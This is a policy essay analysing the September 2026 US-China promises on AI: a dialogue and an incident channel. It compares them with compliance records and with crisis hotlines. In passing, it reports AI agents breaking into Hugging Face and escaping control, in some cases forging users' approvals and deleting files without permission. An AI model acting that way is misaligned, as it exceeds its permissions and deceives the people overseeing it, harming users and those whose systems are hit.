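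The two governments can write a joint statement when they want to. After the Geneva talks of May 2025, they issued their first on trade in many years, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win for the United States* (2025). Their failure to issue one on AI in September 2026 is slight evidence of disagreement, part of which may have been over what to call the technology, since a joint text would have needed one name for it.

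The ranking concerns how well outsiders know what the governments agreed, and is much less informative about whether they will do it. For example, India's Prime Minister's Office and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published identical passages on AI on their websites, in which the two countries' leaders "emphasized the need to strengthen cooperation" on evaluating AI models, among other things. The wording is not in doubt, but it would be hard to name anything either government could do that would break the commitment.

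A spoken claim can also turn out to be accurate. The Chinese spokesman who announced the AI dialogue in May was confirming what Bessent had already said (Malay Mail, 2026). In September, Wang Yi said that the two presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), but neither government's list includes that agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) notes that Xi had suggested something similar to Trump during their talks, so Wang may have been describing a proposal that Trump didn't reject.

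### Obligation, precision and delegation

Once a joint statement is published, outsiders can assess how much it commits governments to do. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues, 2000) proposed three dimensions for comparing international agreements: obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is how strongly a rule binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give a third party to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

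An agreement can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. A treaty that requires "appropriate measures" against dangerous AI would have high obligation but low precision. A political commitment to answer every message within two hours would be precise but carry little obligation. Delegation would be high if an international body could rule that a government had failed to report an incident, and absent if the two governments had to settle the dispute themselves.

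For a joint statement on AI, these dimensions become questions about who must do what and by when, what trigger (the agreed condition for using the channel) creates the duty, and who reviews whether it was done. The verb also matters, because a government that "will notify" has promised more than one that "intends to consider notifying".

A demanding promise might read, hypothetically: "Each government will alert the other's duty officer within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent developed on its territory has entered a computer system in the other country without permission. Every six months, technical staff from both sides will review the alerts and any incidents that went unreported." This specifies a sender, a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a review. It could still be a political commitment, and it delegates nothing to a third party, but it is precise enough for an official to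 act on without further guidance.

### The September texts line by line

The published AI promises are much shorter.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government | What both leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | "AI" throughout | Which systems the promises cover |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it, for the same purpose | Who attends, how often, and what information they bring |
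| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | What counts as an exchange |
| Incidents | They "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" | Who must report what, to whom, how fast, and when the channel opens |

The difference in names matters less than it seems, because SI is now the official American name for AI. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. A later administration that wanted to ignore a Chinese warning could therefore claim that the channel for "SI incidents" never covered ordinary models, but the order would make this a poor excuse.

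The two governments disagree about whether they agreed on the name. The White House listed it as a joint decision. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", which stops short of adopting it. A line in one government's fact sheet is therefore poor evidence of what the other accepted, even on a harmless subject.

The deadline for the next exchange is the most precise part of either text, but it still has several possible meanings. It is "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. A meeting in mid-October would have met only the American deadline. A meeting on 27 November would meet the Chinese deadline, and also the American one if "by November" means by the end of the month. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in *白宫发布"公平与对等"对华关系事实清单* (2026), translated the American phrase as "before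 November", which would put the deadline at 31 October. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the exchange to be the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. Officials on both sides probably had the same month in mind, and the mismatch looks more like loose drafting than a dispute, but either side could use it in an argument if a dispute arose.

The dialogue requires very little. Officials can exchange views without sharing test results, so Trump, who said on 26 September that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, could refuse to share technical data without breaching the text. The American statement that the countries have "established" the dialogue is stronger than the Chinese statement that they agreed on its "establishment", but both call the coming meeting the "next" one, which implies that there has already been one.

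Neither text defines an incident. In The Straits Times' preview of the Shenzhen talks, the investor Stephen Wu asked AFP whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. It is also unclear whether an incident must cross a border, whether a near miss counts, and whether Washington must report an American company's failure before China notices the damage.

A larger gap is that both governments agreed to establish a channel but didn't promise to use it. They could install a secure line, never send a message, and still have kept every commitment they published. The statement also sets no date for opening the line. The November deadline applies only to the dialogue, so the absence of a working channel in early December is disappointing but doesn't breach the text.

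Neither text provides for a review or delegates any authority to an outside body. The American side appears to have intended this. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A government with that view could accept a bilateral review, but it is very unlikely to let an outside body judge its compliance.

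### The Shenzhen claim about military AI

The evidence for the November agreement on military AI is weaker still, because it rests on Bessent's television interview. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

The first of Bessent's rules covers every military decision that AI makes, down to the route of a supply truck, but requires only that a human be involved. An officer who approves a hundred targets at five seconds each is involved, and so perhaps is one who switches the system on and watches. The second rule is stricter because it forbids autonomy, but it applies only to actions that somebody considers major. Neither rule sets clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands. Kitsch Liao of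 the Atlantic Council told VOA that without such limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

The Chinese account is broader and softer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This statement covers all AI and doesn't mention armed forces. It also doesn't say that Trump agreed. The kind of risk is unclear in English. Rediff quotes Xinhua as writing "security risks" where Global Times has "safety risks", because the Chinese word 安全 covers both accidents and attacks.

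The two accounts are compatible. If AI must always remain under human control, military AI must too, and Bessent may have been describing what he took Xi's principle to mean for armed forces. But if the Chinese government had accepted only the general principle, a Chinese officer would have no reason to think it had accepted a rule about "major military actions".

Later texts haven't closed the gap. The White House published a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), on 20 November, but VOA reported the following week that the agreement was in no written statement. By early December Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's military claim, as it had confirmed the dialogue in May. A promise to talk is much easier to confirm than a limit on weapons, so the comparison is imperfect. Biden and Xi's 2024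 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower but better documented. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that the White House put it in writing.

For now, outsiders can reasonably attribute to China only the statements in its own readout. The United States has said more, through its Treasury Secretary on television, but the Treasury Secretary does not command any armed forces.

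### Whether precise promises are firmer

A 24-hour deadline makes a government's failures easier to spot, so a government that plans to fail should find it unattractive. But an exact figure in one government's text may show only what that government hoped to announce. The most precise promise about Chinese conduct in the September fact sheet, for example, is that China will import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028. The Chinese list doesn't mention coal, although it endorses the results of the trade talks in general terms that might include it.

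A promise can also be precise because it is easy to keep. Both texts record that China has leased two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo, but this doesn't show that the two countries will be as reliable about escaped AI agents.

Charles Lipson, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), explained why governments that want an agreement to work may still keep it informal. They may want to avoid a formal, visible pledge or a difficult ratification, expect to revise the terms, or need an agreement quickly. All of these reasons apply to AI. If the two governments had signed a definition of "AI incident" at their Geneva talks in 2024 and written it around people misusing chatbots, it would have missed the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Renegotiating it might have taken longer than building the next generation of models.

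Secrecy can be sensible too. If the governments published the exact level of damage that triggers a warning, criminals and other states would learn how much damage they could do before Washington called Beijing. Companies might also treat the threshold as permission not to report anything below it.

Informal agreements can last. When a five-year US-Soviet agreement limiting nuclear missile launchers expired in October 1977, the two governments didn't sign an extension. Each published its own statement that it would continue to act consistently with the old terms, and both broadly kept to the limits into the 1980s. The AI statements of September 2026 took a similar form, two separate statements with matching content. But the Soviet and American statements were precise despite being informal, because they referred to a detailed text that both sides already had. The AI statements refer to no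 such text, at least in public.

The argument against vague wording is that it gives each side an excuse, just as vague threats give leaders one. A government that keeps quiet about an escaped agent can say that the escape was a cyber incident, not an AI incident, or that the channel was never meant for companies' mistakes. A promise doesn't constrain a government if nobody can show that it was broken. Insincere governments can also cite Lipson's reasons for informality and say that they are being flexible.

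Vagueness also harms sincere governments. If a Chinese hospital finds an American AI agent in its records, American officials might say nothing because they honestly believe that the channel is for threats to national security. Beijing may then conclude that they broke their word. Waking a rival government over nothing could also end a career, so a junior official who doesn't know whether an event qualifies may wait until morning, which is worse for the hospital.

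Vague terms are easiest to defend in definitions that technology will soon make outdated, and much harder to defend in routine procedures. Advances in AI don't make it harder to specify which office receives a message or how soon it must acknowledge one. The two governments could settle those details now, put the reporting threshold in a confidential annex, and revise the threshold every six months. They could still tell the public that the annex exists, who signed it and when they will next review it.

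How much the wording should change an outsider's estimate depends on how often firm governments also prefer vague terms. In an invented example, 30 per cent of firm governments and 10 per cent of the others would accept a precise public text on AI incidents. If an outsider starts from an even chance that a government is firm, a precise text raises the estimate to 75 per cent, while a vague text lowers it only to 44 per cent, because most firm governments would also have chosen vague terms.

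## Whether governments kept similar promises

Vague wording would matter less if governments usually kept their promises anyway. The largest public record of whether they do comes from the University of Toronto. Every year since 1996, volunteers there have scored how well the G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the European Union, has kept its promises. A related team scores the G20, which is larger and includes China.

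### The Toronto scores

The analysts first list the commitments in a summit's published documents. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) requires a commitment to be public, collective, politically binding, about future action and precise enough to measure. Statements with verbs as mild as "seek" and "endorse" qualify, and so do promises to continue existing actions.

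The analysts choose a small number of commitments from that list to assess, such as 20 of the 148 that G7 leaders made at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. They search public documents and news reports for what each member did over roughly the following year. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. They then convert the average score to a percentage, so +1 becomes 100 per cent, 0 becomes 50 and −1 becomes 0.

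The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) puts average compliance with the 2025 commitments at 80 per cent. Partial compliance earns half marks, so this average is higher than the share of promises that members fully kept. Of the 160 individual scores (eight members, twenty promises), 106, or about two thirds, are for full compliance, 45 are for partial compliance and 9 are for failure. The averages for the four previous summits were higher, between 90 and 96 per cent.

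G20 members do somewhat worse. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives an average compliance score of 70 per cent for 13 of the 174 commitments that leaders made in November 2024. China scored 77 per cent and fully kept eight of the 13. The United States fully kept two and scored 27 per cent, the lowest of any member.

Joe Biden made the American promises in Rio, and Donald Trump took office two months later. Trump's administration scored 73 per cent on the promises that Trump himself made at Kananaskis. Part of the explanation is probably that governments keep their own promises and drop their predecessors'. But the Rio list also included climate, gender equality and reform of international institutions, which Trump opposed or cared little about. And according to the G7 Research Group, the United States scored 75 per cent on the promises Biden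 made at the 2024 G7 summit, over a period that included Trump's first four months back in office.

Nancy Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, counts 332 G7 commitments on AI, quantum and other digital subjects, most of them made since 2016. Analysts have assessed only 22. Scott reports that compliance with those 22 averaged 74 per cent, slightly below the G7's overall 78 per cent, and that the United States scored 76 per cent. The six from 2025 averaged 91 per cent on the final scores.

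The content of those six promises is more informative than the average. G7 leaders promised, for example, to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small firms adopt AI, and to use AI in energy systems. None of the six requires a government to hold back a technology or to tell a rival about an embarrassing accident. They are evidence that governments that want to promote AI continue to do so.

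### What a high score can hide

The way promises are selected favours high scores. Wu and Kaur explain that the analysts prefer measurable commitments that a member could at least partly meet within a year. Those criteria are sensible for an annual report, but they exclude promises whose difficult part comes later. The analysts' reliance on public sources also helps governments that publicise their efforts and makes secret breaches almost impossible to score.

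Vague promises also score well. At Kananaskis the leaders were "determined to enhance border management and enforcement", and all eight members received full marks. They also promised to write a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria. No member fully complied, three failed outright, and the average score was 31 per cent. A government can find something to count as better border management in any year, but it can't easily hide the fact that a roadmap is missing.

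Dobson (2026), in *G7 France*, writes that high compliance on development "consistently came from low-cost actions directly within leaders' control". Strong wording seems to make only a modest difference. Kokotsis, also in *G7 France*, gives compliance of 86 per cent for strongly worded energy commitments and 81 per cent for weakly worded ones.

A bigger sample doesn't remove these problems. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* draws on 5,407 assessments of 277 commitments from 2008 to 2018 and concludes that members "generally comply", but the analysts chose and scored those commitments by the same method. That conclusion may also be out of date. According to the G20 Research Group, South Africa's review of the G20's first cycle of presidencies, published in December 2025, found that summit performance had recently declined.

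### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

A closer comparison for AI is a promise of restraint between the United States and China. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop ordinary spying.

Nine months later, the American security company FireEye assessed the results in *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covers 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests. It found 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports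 that security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

It is hard to credit the promise with the fall, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke. An article in Lawfare read FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 break-ins a month in 2014 and fewer than ten from autumn 2015, so there was little left for the promise to reduce. FireEye saw a further dip just before Xi's visit, but thought Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity.

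FireEye offered three other explanations:

- **Reorganisation in China.** Xi was centralising the armed forces' hacking units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain. Some commercial theft may have been moonlighting.
- **Exposure.** From 2013, security companies published detailed accounts of Chinese hacking, including one that traced years of corporate theft to a military unit. These accounts also made it politically easier for Washington to confront Beijing.
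- **American pressure.** The Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and in the weeks before the summit newspapers reported that Obama was preparing sanctions.

Some Obama officials preferred the last explanation, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. If they were right, the promise may still have helped Xi concede without admitting that he had been forced to. The three explanations are compatible, and the data cannot show how much each contributed.

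The count has weaknesses. FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks. Companies often discover a break-in months after it starts, so a report published in June 2016 would have missed some from that spring and exaggerated the decline at the end. If the hackers had become more skilful, they would also have left fewer traces. Still, American intelligence officials quietly agreed that break-ins had declined, according to MIT Technology Review, and undiscovered cases are unlikely to account for the whole decline.

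A perfect count of break-ins wouldn't have shown whether China kept its promise, because the promise banned commercial theft but allowed military espionage. Between September 2015 and June 2016, thirteen of the 72 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One collected data about navigation software at an American technology company. That could have been either, and only somebody who knew where the data went could tell. FireEye also doubted that the Chinese government directed all the groups to the same degree.

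By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its 2015 commitment. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with stealing business secrets in a campaign that had continued into that year, allegedly in association with a branch of China's Ministry of State Security. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the conduct violated the commitment. Beijing denied the accusation. By then a new American president was fighting a trade war with China, so Beijing had less reason to restrain its hackers. The trade war also gave Washington more reason to accuse China.

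An observer could reasonably have judged the 2015 cyber promise kept in June 2016 and broken in December 2018. Anyone who cites it as a precedent for AI should say which year they mean and judge it only on what it covered. In November 2024 Biden complained to Xi about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. Those attacks are arguably more dangerous than commercial theft, but the promise didn't forbid them.

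### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The two governments' first promise about AI required much less of them. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI, and the officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments would score +1 for this on the Toronto scale.

The meeting's results would be hard to score so generously. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the session produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement. The policy newsletter Geopolitechs found "very limited consensus" in the Chinese readout. The version of the readout in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an exchange of views on risks, governance and economic development.

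MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the choice of delegates. The US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. Better matched delegations might have had a more useful discussion, but they would probably still have argued over chips.

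Both governments spoke warmly afterwards and agreed that the talks should continue. Geopolitechs reasonably took this to mean that a second round was likely. None took place before Biden left office eight months later, and the two countries' leaders did not agree to start a dialogue again until May 2026, under another American president. This precedent gives some reason to expect Washington and Beijing to hold a meeting their leaders have promised, but much less reason to expect a follow-up meeting.

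### Human control of nuclear weapons

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of the AI discussions modest and treats a November 2024 statement as the main advance. At their meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary echoed the point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

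MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither government gave anything up, because each already thought it wise to keep humans in charge and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the governments negotiated only when and where to announce this. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review supports this view on the American side, since it had already promised to keep a human "in the loop".

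In May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to match declarations by the United States, Britain and France, and six months later China joined the United States in a similar one. This is evidence of a change in what China was willing to say, but only weak evidence that its nuclear forces changed what they do, because outsiders don't know what those forces did before.

There is no public evidence that either country has broken the promise, but it is hard to imagine what such evidence would be, short of a catastrophe. The statement also doesn't define "control", so a president who had four minutes to approve an AI system's mistaken recommendation to launch would arguably still be complying. The two governments held no formal talks to define the term.

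An observer should therefore leave the 2024 statement out of any tally of kept promises.

### Promises at the AI summits

Governments have also made promises about AI at four international summits. The outcomes of these promises are easier to see than those of the nuclear statement, because several called for something the public could read or visit.

| Summit | What governments promised | What followed |
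|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Support for a shared scientific report on advanced AI | An interim report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A network of government AI safety institutes | The network began work in November 2024, without China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Proposals, before the Paris summit, on when AI risks become severe | The Paris summit ended without agreed thresholds |
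| Paris, February 2025 | Support for an observatory on AI's energy use | The International Energy Agency opened one in April 2025 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on sharing AI tools and knowledge | Few terms precise enough to test so far |

Governments delivered the report, the network and the observatory, which required few resources, offended nobody and gave the officials involved something to show. They missed the most demanding promise, which 27 countries and the European Union made at Seoul, to work on thresholds for severe risk. Those thresholds could have become the basis for telling companies when to stop. China attended the summit but did not join that commitment, so it did not breach it.

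The network shows that a government can keep a promise while the purpose behind it changes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test advanced models, but the new names reflected new priorities. An observer who checked only whether the institutes existed would have missed the change. Companies also made promises at Seoul, and several missed the Paris summit deadline for publishing safety frameworks.

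The New Delhi declaration has more than eighty signatories, including the United States and China, but wide support is easier to win when a text asks for little. The American and British signatures are mildly reassuring because both governments had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, which shows that they don't endorse every AI declaration they are offered.

### Do governments promise only what they already planned?

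Most of the promises kept so far were to do things governments probably wanted to do anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this as a general objection in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They were responding to scholars who had observed that states usually comply with treaties and inferred that enforcement matters little. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the best known of these scholars, blamed most breaches on unclear terms, limited capacity and delay, and recommended helping states to comply instead of punishing them.

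Downs and his colleagues replied that the record might be good because the promises were easy to keep. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States have little reason to break a shallow agreement, so it needs no enforcement, but a deep one does because each side gains by cheating while the other complies. Success with shallow agreements is therefore weak evidence that governments would keep deep ones.

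Suppose governments make 100 promises and keep 80, but would have done 75 of those 80 things anyway. The compliance rate is 80 per cent, but the promises changed what governments did in only five cases. If the governments then make 100 promises that all require them to change course, the earlier rate is almost useless for predicting how many they will keep.

The standard reply is that agreements do change conduct, because officials can cite them to reluctant colleagues and a reversal becomes more embarrassing. Beth Simmons tested this claim on members of the International Monetary Fund in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000). Countries that accept Article VIII of the Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Members could put off accepting it for years, so Simmons could compare those that had accepted with those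 that had not. Those that had accepted were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she allowed for differences in economic circumstances.

Jana von Stein objected in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the two groups might also differ in ways that Simmons could not measure. A government that has decided to open its economy is likely both to accept Article VIII and to avoid restrictions. The Fund also discouraged countries from accepting before they were ready. Von Stein therefore modelled the decision to accept together with the later decision to restrict payments, allowing unmeasured factors to influence both. She estimated that the legal commitment itself had little effect and that the treaty mostly screened countries, attracting those that would have avoided restrictions without it.

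Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They criticised the strong statistical assumptions in von Stein's model, instead matched countries that had accepted the commitment with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect on conduct. They added that a treaty can both screen and constrain, which is surely right. But matching can only make countries alike in the respects that researchers have measured, so an unmeasured change in a finance ministry's views could still explain part of the difference. It remains plausible that binding commitments backed by an active institution change behaviour somewhat. These studies provide less evidence about a political commitment between two presidents.

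If screening keeps unready countries out of an agreement, a signature helps predict a government's conduct even when signing doesn't change that conduct. This works only if something keeps them out. The Fund's staff could tell a finance minister to wait, but nobody stops an unready government from endorsing an AI declaration. Screening also doesn't help an agreement make the world safer, because the signatories that behave well would have done so anyway.

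### How much of the record carries over to AI

A base rate is the share of similar past promises that governments kept. For easy, public cooperative steps, such as holding a meeting or naming an office, about two thirds is a defensible starting point. That was the rate of full compliance in the latest G7 scores, and the AI summits look roughly similar. The estimate should be lower for a promise that a previous government made. It should also be lower for any step that depends on the United States and China staying on good terms, since the G7 consists mostly of allies.

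The Toronto analysts score only published promises, so the G7 rate already reflects publication, and a published statement is no reason to raise it. Evidence can still change the estimate if most of the scored promises lacked it, as with a working telephone line.

No comparable rate can be calculated for promises of restraint or candour between rivals, because this record contains only three cases. According to the United States, China broke the cyber promise within about three years. Governments missed the Seoul deadline on thresholds, and nobody can check whether the nuclear statement has been kept. An observer who needs a number could start at even odds, as a placeholder that any direct evidence should outweigh.

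Setting up the US-China incident channel is an easy cooperative step, so the two-thirds figure is a fair guide to whether it will happen, if slightly high. But the G7's success in helping small firms adopt AI doesn't help predict whether either government would use the channel to admit that a company has lost control of a dangerous model.

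## What named contacts and crisis lines show

An admission of that kind would help only if an engineer noticed the problem and somebody with authority in the other capital believed the warning and acted on it. A point of contact, the named office or official who must send, receive and answer messages, handles only the communication between those steps.

### From an engineer's screen to a decision in Beijing

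Suppose an AI agent built by an American company gets into the records of a Chinese hospital late on a Saturday night. Beijing benefits from a warning only if six things happen:

1. The company notices that the agent has escaped and works out where it went.
2. The company tells the US government.
3. An American official decides that the event meets the trigger for using the channel.
4. The American contact sends a message.
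5. The Chinese contact reads the message and acknowledges it.
6. Somebody in Beijing with the necessary authority acts, perhaps by disconnecting the hospital and telling the armed forces that it is not under attack.

If each step works nine times in ten, and failure at one step doesn't make failure at another more likely, the chain works only 53 per cent of the time. Flawless contacts at both ends would raise that to 66 per cent. But if the company reports only half the incidents it finds, the figure is 36 per cent even with flawless contacts. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government could appoint excellent contacts and still fail to warn anyone.

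An AI company may be slow to notice that its own agents have caused an incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. Had the victim been a Chinese hospital, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing over a crisis line until a week after the break-in ended.

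Companies may also have no duty to tell the government. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes US regulation of AI models as light and notes that some recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported themselves. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, does require large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15-day reports go to the state's emergency services office, which has no line to the Chinese government.

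Since November 2025, China's internet regulator has required operators of critical systems to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and other network operators within four. These rules mainly cover incidents that harm the operator's own systems. A hospital whose systems were broken into would have to report it quickly, but it is less clear that a Chinese AI company would have to report damage its AI agent caused abroad.

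In both countries, then, the victim's government could easily learn of an incident before the developer's government does. A channel used only to admit responsibility would carry no messages in such a case. The channel would be more useful if Beijing could also ask, "Is this yours?", and Washington had to reply by a fixed time.

### Who decides that an incident counts

Triolo, the consultant who stressed company reporting, told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's trigger is easier to justify to an official woken at night, but it may come too late, since a warning is most useful before the harm occurs.

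If the trigger for reporting an incident were too sensitive, the contacts would receive too many messages. A commentary in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), cites a British research centre that had counted 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by 9 August 2026, including 306 in July. Most did no real damage. In some, an agent had forged a user's approval or deleted files without permission. If the governments reported every such case, each contact would handle about ten a day at July's rate and would soon stop reading them carefully.

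Huxiu's commentator also asks who would judge whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. A government that judges for itself can keep quiet about anything embarrassing, but judging jointly would require the governments to discuss an incident before they know whether it has to be reported. One solution is to let either side send a message whenever it likes and make only the reply compulsory, so that the sender's judgement matters much less.

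Companies would not be in a position to report some AI incidents. According to Huxiu's account of a CNN report, American intelligence analysts used an AI chatbot in spring 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and its output wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation before a senior analyst realised that the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter, so the story depends on CNN's anonymous sources. If it is accurate, the people who needed to warn Beijing were in the armed forces, and a reporting duty on AI companies would not have helped.

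### What a name settles and what it leaves open

When a government names a contact, the other government knows where to send a message, and one office is responsible if nobody replies. Without a named contact, governments can lose hours.

A duty officer can answer a call at three in the morning but can't order a company to shut down its agents, and the minister who can is often asleep, in meetings or travelling. The sensible arrangement is a junior desk with written permission to wake the minister, which is as important as the desk itself. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. That can happen only if somebody has decided in advance who may interrupt them.

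Contact offices in Beijing and Washington must be staffed around the clock. Beijing is thirteen hours ahead of Washington in winter, so 9 a.m. in Beijing is 8 p.m. in Washington. If both offices worked from nine to five, they would never be open at the same time.

Translation can change what a message means. Chinese, for example, uses the same word for "safety" and "security". Each side can write in its own language and leave translation to the recipient. The sender then doesn't have to translate in a hurry, but each side needs a competent translator on every shift.

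An arrangement that depends on one person also needs deputies. China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, disappeared from public view in August 2023 and lost the post two months later. A foreign government that had listed only Li's private number would have had nobody to call. American officials resign and change jobs too, so naming an office is safer than naming a person.

### The Washington–Moscow line

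The United States and the Soviet Union settled most of these questions before they opened the best-known crisis line. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, transmit and translate. On 20 June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum establishing a direct link, and by 30 August they had a pair of teleprinter circuits working. The memorandum required each government to keep the link running continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. An annex specified the cable route, a radio backup and the equipment. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators exchanged test messages every hour.

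The Moscow–Washington hotline had its first serious use on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message to President Lyndon Johnson. The American end of the line was in the Pentagon, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled having to order the military to extend it to the White House. Nearly four years of successful tests had apparently not exposed this flaw, because they showed only that the machines worked, not that a message would reach the president.

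The leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. The most relevant to AI came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. An American warning that an AI agent had escaped by accident would serve the same purpose.

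Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop its advance. American officials checked the Russian text to confirm that the word "military" was there, and Johnson sent the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The leaders could use the line for threats as well as reassurance. It helped because both wanted to avoid a war with each other and could say so quickly, but it is hard to know how much worse they would have done with ordinary diplomatic cables.

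### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, and opened them on 1 April 1988. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. They handle routine, formatted messages between governments, mostly notifications under arms control agreements. Leaders use the older hotline for emergencies.

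Under the New START nuclear treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or five to six a day. Staff who handle that many messages know whether the equipment works, who is on shift at the other end and what a normal message looks like. But the exchanges depended on politics. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and most of the notifications stopped that year, although the two sides kept announcing missile launches to each other under a separate agreement.

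In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed that officials could also use the centres for urgent questions about cyber incidents, a subject much closer to AI. They also added a direct voice line between senior cyber officials in the White House and the Kremlin. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration sent a message through the centres warning Moscow against interfering in the American election. The warning arrived, but Russian intelligence had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. Such channels can deliver a warning about deliberate conduct, but the warning may not give the recipient any reason to stop.

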